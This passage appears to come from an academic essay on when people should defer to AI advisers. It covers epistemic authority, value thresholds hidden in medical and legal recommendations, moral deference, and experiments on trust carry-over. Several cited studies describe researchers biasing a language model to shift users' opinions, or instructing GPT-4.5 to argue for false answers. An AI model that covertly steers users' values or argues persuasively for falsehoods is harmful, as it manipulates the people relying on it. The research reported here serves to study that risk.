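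Authorities sometimes overlook things that a layperson knows. Lange worries that people who can't see how a system reached its answer, but know that it has an excellent record, will assume its answer already accounts for everything they could add. Pre-emption can also trap people in a community with bad authorities, such as the pastor in Lackey's example. A human authority may reveal that he is unreliable by contradicting himself or breaking his profession's rules, while an AI system gives few such signs and may also control what its users read. A doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis in place of her own reasoning gives up her grounds for the belief and gains no others.

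The last worry applies more to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which can explain any answer at length. But these explanations don't remove the problem because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, an AI system can give a wrong explanation for a right answer, or the reverse. Lange worries that users will overestimate AI, but he offers no experiment to support this prediction.

### How different is Lange's default?

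Lange proposes a total-evidence view, on which the output is one reason among the user's others. In practice he gives her a rule. She should withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

1. Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the system's validated domain.
2. Reliability undermining: evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
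4. Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

"Otherwise", Lange writes, the user "defers". This sounds much like pre-emption, and its defenders could accept all four exceptions.

| Lange's ground | Why a defender of pre-emption can accept it |
|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | An authority has authority only in a domain |
| Reliability undermining | Zagzebski lets people stop treating someone as an authority |
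| Conflicting authority | Grundmann lets laypeople use the opinions of other experts |
| Novel evidence | Grundmann's argument doesn't apply to evidence the expert lacks |

When none of the four grounds applies, a user who follows Lange's view reaches the same answer as one who follows Zagzebski's. The user's own reasons may still count in principle, but they never change what she concludes. For a patient who knows no medicine, the two views are nearly the same in practice.

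The two views differ more for people who know something about the subject. Lange's user can be more confident when the system agrees with her, and she can use her own medical knowledge as evidence that it keeps making errors, which Grundmann would not allow. She can also break ties. If two advisers who are each right 90% of the time disagree, a user who has replaced her own reasons has no basis for choosing between them, but one who has kept her reasons can go with her own answer and be right 70% of the time, provided all the errors are independent.

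Opacity is also a problem for Lange's view. To apply the fourth ground, a user has to judge what the system plausibly left out, but she can't inspect what an opaque system considered. She could tell a chatbot about the missing fact and ask again, as Lange suggests, but she first has to realise that it is missing.

Lange also claims that his rule protects professionals from losing their skills, because they must stay alert for reasons not to defer. Whether it does depends on how they apply it. A radiologist who reads each scan before looking at the AI's output will keep her skills and may catch errors. If she looks at the output first and then asks herself whether anything seems wrong, she is still following the rule but may lose her skills.

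### When the question falls outside the domain

Domain mismatch is the most important of Lange's grounds for anyone who wants to defer on only one type of question. Suppose the user now asks the same adviser about her lease. On tenancy law the adviser is right only 60% of the time, while she is still right 70% of the time, and their errors are again independent. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 46, and the adviser is right on just 18 of those (39%). If she keeps deferring, she gets 60 right instead of 70, although deferring to the same adviser on medicines got her 20 more right per 100.

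The usual measure of over-reliance doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a person who always follows an adviser scores 100% whether this helps or harms them.

| Domain and policy | Right answers out of 100 | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, keeps her own answers | 70 | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Medicines, always follows the adviser | 90 | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Tenancy law, keeps her own answers | 70 | 12 of 40 (30%) |
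| Tenancy law, always follows the adviser | 60 | 40 of 40 (100%) |

On medicines, the user could bring her score down to 30% by ignoring the adviser, but she would get 20 more questions wrong.

Raees and Papangelis found a newer pair of measures in about half of the experiments they reviewed, but these measures don't solve this problem. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the adviser scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance in both domains.

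These measures reflect how many researchers define appropriate reliance, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis say that people who follow a highly accurate system on everything are merely complying with it, even if they do better as a result. By this definition, nobody who leaves a whole type of question to an adviser can be relying appropriately. The ability to catch errors is worth measuring, but a patient who lacks it may still be right to defer to her doctor.

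### Three conditions for a sound limited delegation

Three conditions must hold before a person can safely rely on an adviser in one domain and on her own judgment in the rest, whether the adviser's verdict replaces her own reasons or is weighed with them.

The track-record argument depends on the adviser being better than she is within the domain. A high score isn't enough if hers is higher, nor is a good record on another type of question. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet his standard for authority, which includes sustained accuracy in the domain and continuing checks on it. He thinks the ones that come close are narrow tools, such as medical-imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation.

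**She can tell when a question falls outside the domain.** If half of her questions are about medicines and half about her lease, and she sorts them correctly, she gets 80 out of 100 right. If she can't sort them and defers on everything, she gets 75, which is still better than the 70 she would get alone. Deferring on everything stays better than answering alone until two-thirds of her questions are about the lease. Someone who can't tell which questions fall outside the domain may therefore find that she does better overall by deferring on everything, and have little reason to suspect that it is making her worse at dealing with her landlord.

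A user will usually need outside feedback to notice that an adviser is failing and stop relying on it. If she answers each question herself before she looks at the advice, she will disagree with the adviser about 34 times in 100 on medicines and 46 times in 100 on tenancy law. Over ten questions, that is three or four disagreements compared with four or five, a difference nobody would notice. Outside feedback can come late. A tenant who gets bad advice about her notice period may find out only when the landlord's lawyer writes to her.

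If a person stops forming her own opinions, she won't notice disagreements with the adviser. Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority and Thinking for Oneself*, says it would be an "epistemic catastrophe" if laypeople gave up thinking for themselves altogether, although he also holds that they should ignore their own evidence when an expert has given an opinion. He admits that the two claims are hard to reconcile. One way to reconcile them is for a person to keep working out her own answers, even while she acts on the adviser's, so that she can compare the two.

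## Where does one type of question end and another begin?

Unlike the last section's questions about medicines or a lease, real questions are often of more than one type. If a patient asks "Should I have this mole removed?", a dermatologist can estimate the chance that the mole is cancerous. But the answer also depends on how much the patient minds a scar, which the dermatologist can't learn from medical training. Someone who delegates health decisions to an adviser may therefore hand over, without noticing, some judgements about what matters to her.

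### The value judgement inside a recommendation

Suppose a doctor or a program has to decide whether to recommend a biopsy. There are two possible mistakes. A needless biopsy has a cost, C1, and failing to biopsy a real cancer has another, C2. These costs include pain, fear and lost years as well as money. If the chance of cancer is p, the expected cost of doing the biopsy is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of not doing it is p × C2. The biopsy is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

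p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If it counts as 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. A patient with a 7% chance of cancer falls between the two thresholds. The table covers 100 hypothetical patients like her and counts each needless biopsy as one unit of harm.

| A missed cancer is | Threshold | Harm if all 100 have a biopsy | Harm if none do | Advice |
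|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times as bad | 5% | 93 | 7 × 19 = 133 | Biopsy |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 93 | 7 × 9 = 63 | No biopsy |

The medical facts are the same in both rows. Medicine can supply the 7% and describe what a biopsy or a late diagnosis is like, but it can't determine whether the right figure is 19 or 9. A program that displays "biopsy recommended" has already applied a figure of this kind. A patient who sees only the recommendation can't tell which figure was used, and the advice could be wrong for her even if the program's probabilities are perfectly accurate.

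Whether the threshold for a biopsy is 5% or 10% changes the advice only for patients whose chance of cancer falls between the two. Someone with a 40% chance should have the biopsy either way, and someone with a 1% chance should not. A patient gives up little by delegating in clear cases like these, but she won't know whether her case is clear unless she sees the probability.

A judge who decides whether to detain a defendant before trial faces the same calculation. If releasing someone who then commits a crime is four times as bad as jailing someone who wouldn't have, the threshold for detention is a 20% risk. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. A defendant with a 30% risk would therefore be jailed under the first threshold but released under the second. A court risk score can at most estimate the defendant's risk, not how bad each mistake would be. Asking the defendant about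 his values wouldn't settle that either. Both mistakes in the biopsy decision fall on the patient herself, but here a mistaken detention harms the defendant and a mistaken release harms a possible victim.

Investors' thresholds differ too. Suppose two savers hear that shares have a 15% chance of falling sharply this year. One needs a house deposit in the spring and thinks a crash would be 9 times as bad as missing a year's gains, so her threshold for selling is 10% and she should sell. The other is thirty years from retirement and thinks a crash would be 3 times as bad, so his threshold is 25% and he should hold. An adviser can't decide what to recommend from the forecast alone, which is one reason professional managers work to a mandate.

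### Asking for the patient's values first

Rosalind McDougall, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, raised this problem about IBM's Watson for Oncology in *Computer knows best?* (2019). The system used a cancer patient's records to sort possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, which McDougall took to mean that it was meant to maximise lifespan. But some patients would accept a shorter life to avoid chemotherapy. She warned that if a system's value judgements are "fixed and covert", medicine could shift back towards paternalism, with the computer rather than the doctor deciding what is best for the patient.

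Disease-free survival measures how long patients live without the cancer returning, which is different from how long they live overall, and choosing that measure was also a value judgement.

McDougall anticipated the objection that doctor and patient can still discuss the ranked list of treatments. She thought the patient's values should determine the ranking, and that it was too late to consider them once someone else's values had shaped the list. She called for "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments differently for patients with different aims.

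Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had failed to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. On his view, a ranking by survival informs the patient about survival, and she is free to choose a lower-ranked treatment. This is fair for a patient who reads the list that way. But a patient who has delegated the choice will take whatever is at the top, so the ranking determines which treatment she gets.

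A better reply splits the question in two. The patient first says what matters to her, and the system then works out which treatment serves it best. This is close to what McDougall wanted, and it would let the patient delegate only the technical part. She may not need to say much. At a 7% chance of cancer, having a biopsy and not having one are equally good if a missed cancer is 93 ÷ 7, or about 13, times as bad as a needless biopsy. She only has to say whether she thinks a missed cancer is more or less than 13 times as bad.

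Choosing between chemotherapy and palliative care is harder. A patient must weigh nausea, extra months and time at home, and she may not know what she thinks until somebody explains what each option involves. McDougall discusses writers on shared decision-making who want doctors to help patients examine their values as well as state them. An AI system could also help with this, but it would then influence the values supposed to guide it.

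*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues that gives some reason to worry about this. People wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the experimenters had biased for or against it. They were more likely than a control group to take the model's side, both in their posts and when asked for their opinions afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. People may hold their views on cancer treatment more firmly than their views on social media, but a patient who works out her priorities with an assistant's help could still find it hard to tell which of them were hers to begin with.

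Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose estimating an AI system's effect on autonomy by value-congruence, or how well patients' choices match their values. They borrow the idea from research on patient decision aids, such as booklets that explain treatment options. This measure should detect a system that steers patients towards longevity when they want comfort. It could miss a system that had changed what patients said they wanted, because their choices would then match their stated values.

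### Should anyone hand over moral questions?

A patient's view of how bad a needless biopsy would be is a judgement about her own life, but a judge's view of how bad it is to detain someone needlessly concerns other people and could be morally mistaken. If some people are better than others at moral questions, deferring to them might seem sensible.

*What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that it is appropriate to defer to a botanist about plants. But in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) find it odd to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so.

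The philosopher Alison Hills thinks this person lacks moral understanding. He may be right about meat, but he can't explain why or work out what follows about leather. Hills therefore thinks adults have strong reasons not to defer on moral questions, though she allows for exceptions. Sarah McGrath, who is often grouped with Hills, mainly raises a puzzle about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts, as there are facts about geography, deferring to a moral expert should be as acceptable as deferring to a geographer. Most people feel that it isn't, and moral realists, who believe in such facts, need to explain why.

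*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion about moral deference in the same way as the suspicion about deferring, on any subject, to a peer who is no better placed than oneself. If this is right, deferring on moral questions is not off limits in principle, but people rarely have good evidence that somebody else is better at them. This lack of evidence is a particular problem with AI advisers. Researchers can check a diagnostic program's answers against biopsy results, but there is no agreed set of answers about when to break a promise.

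In *Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and so must sometimes defer to someone who is more likely to be right. For example, a manager who knows he is too harsh on employees who remind him of his brother might ask a fairer colleague whether one of them deserves to be dismissed, and accept her answer. If he insisted on deciding for himself, he would be risking the employee's job for the sake of his own moral growth.

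Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, shows how both sides could be partly right. It may be better to reach a moral truth oneself than to take it from someone else, but if doing so takes a lot of effort or is unlikely to succeed, a person should perhaps still defer almost every time. This seems the most sensible view. It allows Enoch's manager to defer, because he has watched his colleague deal with staff for years, but a chatbot's user seldom has such evidence about its moral judgement.

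Enoch's argument also gives the biopsy patient little reason to let an adviser weigh the two mistakes for her. An adviser could do this better than she could only if it knew what she cares about better than she does. Even then, Raz's independence condition might mean that she should decide for herself.

People don't seem to keep moral questions to themselves in practice. Landes, Francis and Everett ran three experiments with British participants on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online.

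- In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written, but half of them believed that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than people who read generous advice, by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.
- In the second, 490 people first asked a chatbot for other advice. For half of them it talked nonsense, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. They rated this chatbot far lower, but its advice on the dilemma moved them about as much.
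- In the third, the chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops can become sentient. Good reasons persuaded people no more than none. Absurd reasons pushed them about 7 points the other way.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice if it "seems good enough", which may overstate how much they defer. Participants already knew about the extra $100, the main reason to sell the laptop online, so stating it may have added little. The third experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice. But the first two experiments show that a chatbot's advice can change people's moral judgements, even when they have a low opinion of the chatbot.

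### Where people draw the line

People may not simply want an adviser that tells them to do what they already favour. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma is whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who ranks caring for others above achievement, the replies were as follows:

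| Advice | Reason | Chosen, across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Stay at home | Sustaining a friendship means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser shared the participants' values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to show them alternatives. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have chosen the third adviser simply because they wanted to stay at home.

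The participants then considered giving the same advisers new tasks, such as making an apology or screening job applicants. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult an adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The subject made much less difference. Participants refused to let an adviser act in 37% of personal tasks and 40% of tasks that affected others. These choices were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks used different situations from the others. But people limited the advisers mainly by how much control they gave up, not by type of question. Wolff's patient, by contrast, gave his doctor full control of one subject.

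The line may also move. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of 448 software developers, found that their sense of accountability for a task predicted whether they would let AI do the work. Whether they would let it decide on their behalf depended instead on the demands of the task and how closely they identified with it. Experience with AI and tolerance for risk shifted these limits, and the paper warns that a fixed list of tasks to withhold from AI would be brittle. A personal list of questions never to ask a chatbot would probably be brittle too.

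### Who decides what type of question it is?

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis asks a chatbot whether to tell her employer. Her question is partly about how the disease will progress, partly about employment law, and partly about how private a person she is. If her policy is to defer to the chatbot only on health, somebody has to separate these parts before she can apply it.

Wolff's patient gets help sorting his questions. His doctor's licence covers medicine, and if he complains about being sacked, she will tell him to see a lawyer. The chatbot user has to sort her question herself or leave it to the chatbot, in which case she is deferring to it about how far to defer. The chatbot might treat her question as medical and tell her that being open reduces stress. Because it was right about her medication, she could follow this advice and lose a job.

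The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends that any delegation of decisions to an AI application be explicitly defined and intended, and generally not secret. A hospital can do this when it buys a system, but a person who types a mixed question into a chatbot may never reach a point where she defines what she is delegating. Even the hospital can openly delegate biopsy recommendations without anyone mentioning that the software is set to count a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

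Buijsman and colleagues point out that users often can't tell when an AI system is operating outside its scope. Radiologists can see when a patient fails to hold his breath during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be inaccurate. Most AI systems give no comparable sign. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a program that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids might be addicted. It screens their entire history of buying medication, so it can count painkillers bought for a pet as evidence about the owner.

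They recommend warnings for such cases. For example, software could flag prescriptions from vets, or data unlike anything in the system's training set. This might work well for pets, but it wouldn't help the biopsy patient. Her scan may be entirely ordinary, and she should question the threshold behind the recommendation. Their follow-up, *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), argues that the role people give an AI system is crucial to autonomy even when the system reports how uncertain it is. Telling the patient "7%" helps her only if she or her doctor can then choose the threshold.

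### Autonomy within one domain

*Autonomy by Design* is mainly about domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular area of skill. It consists of competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the domain, and authenticity, which means that the values behind those judgements are really one's own. By Wolff's definition, however, a competent person who obeys orders still forfeits her autonomy.

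If people can lose autonomy in one domain while keeping it in others, limited deference is at least possible. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez don't think every such loss is a problem. A programmer who can no longer write much code unaided may be no worse off if she produces better programs with an assistant. They worry more about people losing control over their values or the ability to make decisions. People can often regain lost competence, sometimes just by removing the AI system, but someone whose values have shifted may not know there is anything to regain.

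Their evidence on competence is suggestive. In one study, students gave classmates better feedback with prompts from an AI tool, then wrote shorter and more generic comments after the researchers removed it. The authors concede that the students may have come to depend on the tool without learning from it, rather than lost a skill. In another study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to work unaided.

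A patient who delegates medical questions has little medical skill to lose, but seeing where the technical part of a domain ends takes some knowledge of that domain. A dermatologist knows that a colleague might reasonably set a different threshold for a biopsy, while a patient who knows no medicine may assume there is one right threshold. The people with the most reason to delegate are therefore often the least able to notice a value judgement in the advice. They could start by asking whether another patient with the same test results might sensibly choose differently.

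## Does trust in an AI adviser stay within the domain where it was earned?

A user whose AI assistant was right about her medication can expect it to be right about her lease too, even though she knows that a lease is not a medical question. Belief carry-over is the effect that a person's opinion of an AI system on one task has on how well they expect it to do on the next. If the effect is strong, someone who meant to delegate only decisions about her health may start deferring to the assistant on tenancy law too, where she may do worse than if she had decided for herself.

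### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether trust carries over from one task to another. They had 240 American adults do three tasks in random order with the same simulated assistant: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering general-knowledge questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to get 30% right on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

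Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200 decisions. Before each task, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right. In every round, they chose whether to answer the question themselves or let the assistant do it. After choosing, they saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, then estimated the assistant's accuracy again. Because they chose before seeing the assistant's answer, a persuasive explanation couldn't sway them, so the choice is a fairly pure measure of deference.

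Participants who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Those who rated it higher were more likely to let it answer, but among participants who gave it the same rating, those who were more confident in themselves let it answer less often. After adjusting for ratings at the end of the previous task, participants' starting ratings were much the same for all three tasks, although the assistant was three times as accurate on pictures as on grammar. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people form one overall impression of a multipurpose assistant and carry it from task to task.

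The 3-point figure probably exaggerates how much the experience of one task affected the next, because some people think well of machines in general and give high estimates both times. Participants' estimates at the start of a task were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation. Other ways of calculating the link, given in the paper's appendix, produce very different results.

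| What is 10 points higher on the earlier task | How the calculation treats participants | Rise in the next starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Final estimate | Pools everyone | 4.3 points |
| Final estimate | Partly allows for each person's usual level (main result) | 3.0 points |
| Final estimate | Compares each person only with herself | 0.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| Assistant's actual accuracy | Partly allows for each person's usual level | 0.9 points |

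Comparing each participant only with herself removes the effect of her general attitude to AI, and the link almost vanishes. Biswas and colleagues don't discuss this result, which may understate the real carry-over because each person moved to a new task only twice. If a participant happened to start her second task optimistic, she would tend to finish it with a high estimate too, and her start on the third task would then look low by comparison.

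The last row is the best evidence, because the order of the tasks was random. It implies that someone who came from the picture questions started the next task about 5 points higher than someone who came from grammar. By the paper's estimate of how beliefs relate to choices, that difference would raise a person's chance of letting the assistant answer from 50% to about 52%. So a little trust carried over, but people's opinions of AI before the study seem to have mattered more.

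Trust might carry over more in ordinary use. Participants worked through a tutorial before each task, which made the change of task obvious, but a chatbot user could easily miss such a change. They also learned the right answer after every round, and chatbot users usually don't get that feedback. On the other hand, participants had only a bonus of up to £3 at stake, and someone with more to lose might think harder about whether the chatbot knows the subject.

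### Is it a mistake to carry trust over?

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational, arguing that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. This benchmark seems too strict, because a system's performance on one task can be evidence about its performance on another, just as a student who gets top marks in physics is probably good at maths.

Suppose that the accuracy of AI systems varies equally widely on two tasks, and that ρ is the correlation between them. The best straight-line forecast for a particular system is then:

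expected accuracy on the new task = average on the new task + ρ × (accuracy on the old task − average on the old task)

If ρ is 0.3, a user should expect a system that is 10 points better than average on the old task to be 3 points better than average on the new one. The participants' 3 points would be about right in that case, but too many if ρ were 0.1 and too few if it were 0.6. An estimate based on ten answers is unreliable, so a careful person would carry over somewhat less than ρ suggests, though still more than zero unless the two abilities are unrelated.

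In this experiment, carrying trust over happened to mislead people. The assistant's accuracy differed on each task, so anyone moving on from its best task went to one where it was less accurate. Participants had no way of knowing this. Outside the laboratory, some carryover is reasonable, but the right amount depends on the subjects. An assistant that misreads questions about medicines will probably misread questions about leases too, but a good record on drug interactions is little evidence that it knows the local rules on notice periods.

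In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 sets of test problems in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. Their framework allows a rational person to generalise from one question to another.

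When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their estimate. So they trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later questions. It predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would make people doubt the model on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their view of its arithmetic. People therefore seem to draw boundaries between subjects, at least when they have seen only one answer. Ten good answers in a row might create a more general impression, but the researchers didn't test this.

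People sometimes misjudged how far the model's competence extended. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question about how much of their income people spend, then got a basic sum wrong. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the sum right, which would be a safe inference about an economist.

Vafa and colleagues also compared people's predicted expectations with the real answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who would rely on a model whenever she thought it was more likely to be right than wrong. It came last for a user who required 99% confidence because mistakes would be very serious. The scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now old, so the ranking itself matters little. But the result illustrates how a more capable model can be riskier to rely on if its good answers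 make people overconfident about questions it can't answer.

People may also expect AI systems to perform more consistently across subjects than humans do. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 online workers to answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths, and to guess the scores of a teammate. Each worker's teammate was either an AI system or another person. The workers expected an AI teammate's performance to vary less between types of question than a human teammate's. Those who never saw the real scores expected an AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and a person to beat them by 0.8.

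Wolff's patient has no reason to expect legal knowledge from his doctor, because he knows roughly how people become doctors. The workers had no such knowledge about their AI teammate. Kelly and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots. Users today may know more about what chatbots do badly.

### How distrust spreads

Bad experiences with an AI seem to affect people's expectations about other questions more than good ones do. Vafa and colleagues' small model predicted a 46% chance that seeing a wrong answer would change someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

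Errors on easy questions seem particularly damaging. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change how well people expected the system to do on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower their expectations. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people thought a system less accurate if its errors were on easy tasks. This is a sensible way to judge people, since someone who can't add is unlikely to manage calculus, but it works less well for a system like Llama-2. A user who first saw it fail the basic sum might not have relied on it for the economics question, which it could answer.

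Distrust can also spread from one system to another, as in two experiments described by Biswas and colleagues. In a 2024 experiment by Benjamin Richardson and colleagues, participants used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use the other, unrelated algorithms. In a 2025 experiment by Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues, participants saw either an AI system or a human behave harmfully. Those who saw the AI system do so trusted AI systems in general less, and this effect was stronger than the equivalent effect for humans.

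If people judge human advisers more individually than AI advisers, a patient whose doctor misdiagnoses her may find another doctor, but one whose chatbot misdiagnoses her may also come to distrust the software that reads her scans. If that software is good, her distrust would lead to under-reliance. The three-task experiment could have had the same effect on a small scale. Participants who went from grammar to pictures had just seen the assistant get seven of ten questions wrong, and the 5-point difference in starting estimates suggests that they expected less of it just as it was about to become reliable.

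### How quickly people change their minds

Mistaken expectations would do little harm if people soon corrected them. To find out how far participants should have revised their estimates after each answer, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly participants held their first estimates. They therefore asked each participant, before she started a task, what she would think if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong.

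Suppose she starts at 70 and says she would go up to 73 or down to 63. She is behaving as if she had already seen nine answers, because a tenth would move her by exactly those amounts. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives:

change in belief = (result − belief so far) ÷ (answers her first estimate was worth + answers seen)

The result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After one wrong answer, she should move down 7 points, because (0 − 70) ÷ (9 + 1) = −7. After ten answers with only three right, as in the grammar task, she should be at 49.

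Participants moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as the rule prescribed in the main estimate, and 47% to 49% as far when the researchers used looser standards for including participants' forecasts. If the woman in the example moved half as far as the rule prescribed, she would still put the assistant's accuracy at about 60% after ten grammar questions, twice the true figure.

The calculation starts from people's own forecasts, so it suggests that they changed their minds less than they had said they would. Some of the shortfall could be an artefact, because if people answered the hypothetical questions carelessly, the errors would make updating look slower than it was. Slow updating also stops someone from abandoning a good adviser over one odd mistake. It does more harm when they enter a new domain with a high opinion of an assistant that is bad at it.

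### Do people give up on an adviser that is always wrong?

These participants saw the right answer after every round. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people don't see it. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

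In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many people it persuaded in that last conversation.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Told the right answers? | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
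| 1 | One she was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | One she was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | One she was sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | One she was sure about, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers trusted the bad assistant less, though in the first experiment it still persuaded most of them. They could have done very well by using its record, since doing the opposite of what an always-wrong adviser recommends on two-option questions works as well as following one that is always right. People who didn't learn the answers didn't distinguish between the good assistant and the bad one. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

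Participants were selective about what they believed. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who received no feedback gave way 81% of the time when the assistant disagreed with them and was right, but only 48% of the time when it was wrong. They rejected many false claims, but this did not affect how they treated the assistant in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even with feedback, most people in the first experiment took the bad assistant's advice, and shortly afterwards participants rated it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability.

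Participants who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start but not clearly harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

Not all the persuasion in these figures was deference. Participants who found the argument convincing were doing something closer to checking the evidence themselves, though the assistant might have misrepresented that evidence. In the third experiment, some people received only a one-line message from the assistant stating the answer, with no argument or discussion. Among those without feedback, the message persuaded 19% after four right answers and 16% after four wrong ones. With feedback, the figures were 25% and 6%. Most of the assistant's influence therefore came from the conversation.

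Someone who wants to defer to an assistant on only one type of question can still be persuaded by its answers to others. For example, a woman may resolve never to take a chatbot's word about the law, but still read its explanation of her lease and find that she agrees. She hasn't broken her rule, but she is no better protected against a bad answer than if she had deferred.

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. All participants received feedback and talked to either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers called both "an advisor", though 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

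A good record therefore helped the AI adviser much more than the human ones. But the human advisers were ordinary people the researchers had told what to argue, and some of them supported true answers with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Their listeners may have had good reason to discount a run of right answers, and people would probably treat a doctor's record differently.

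All four experiments used short conversations in a single sitting, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The researchers also instructed the assistant to defend false answers, and these defenses may be more persuasive than its unintentional errors. The experiments did not test whether trust spreads between domains, since nearly all the questions were of a similar kind.

These experiments cast doubt on the idea that AI advisers earn people's trust. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before anyone had seen a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues think trust in these systems starts high and falls only when people see evidence of failure. If so, a user might believe an assistant about her lease even if she had never asked it about her health.

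## What happens when clinicians rely on AI for a diagnosis?

Wolff's patient trusts a doctor with his health, and that doctor may now be asking an AI system for a diagnosis. She should be as able as anyone to rely on the system only as far as its record warrants, and better able than volunteers answering physics questions in an online experiment. She has trained for years in medicine, she is responsible for the result, and she can often check the advice against the patient in front of her.

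### When the advice is wrong

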